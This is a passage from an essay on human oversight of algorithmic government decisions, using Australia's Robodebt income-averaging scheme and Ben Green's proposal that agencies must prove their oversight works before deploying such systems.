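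Robodebt shows why a reviewer is no substitute for a sound system. The scheme spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, so someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six appeared to have unreported earnings. A careful official could have cleared individual claimants, but the calculation would have kept producing false debts.

Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the agency's case and reject it. The burden of proof would move from the overseer, who now has to catch the system's errors, to the agency that wants to use the system.

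This demand is stricter than Article 14's and fits the experimental findings better, since adding a person improves the result in some tasks and worsens it in others. It would be practical for systems that handle many similar cases. A welfare agency, for example, could plant known errors among real claims and publish how many its staff caught. The method is weakest for rare disasters, because an army can't learn from ordinary exercises how a crew will react to a fault that nobody has imagined. A system whose main risk is a rare disaster might never clearly pass Green's test, and a government would then have to decide whether to do without the system or accept oversight that it can't show to work.
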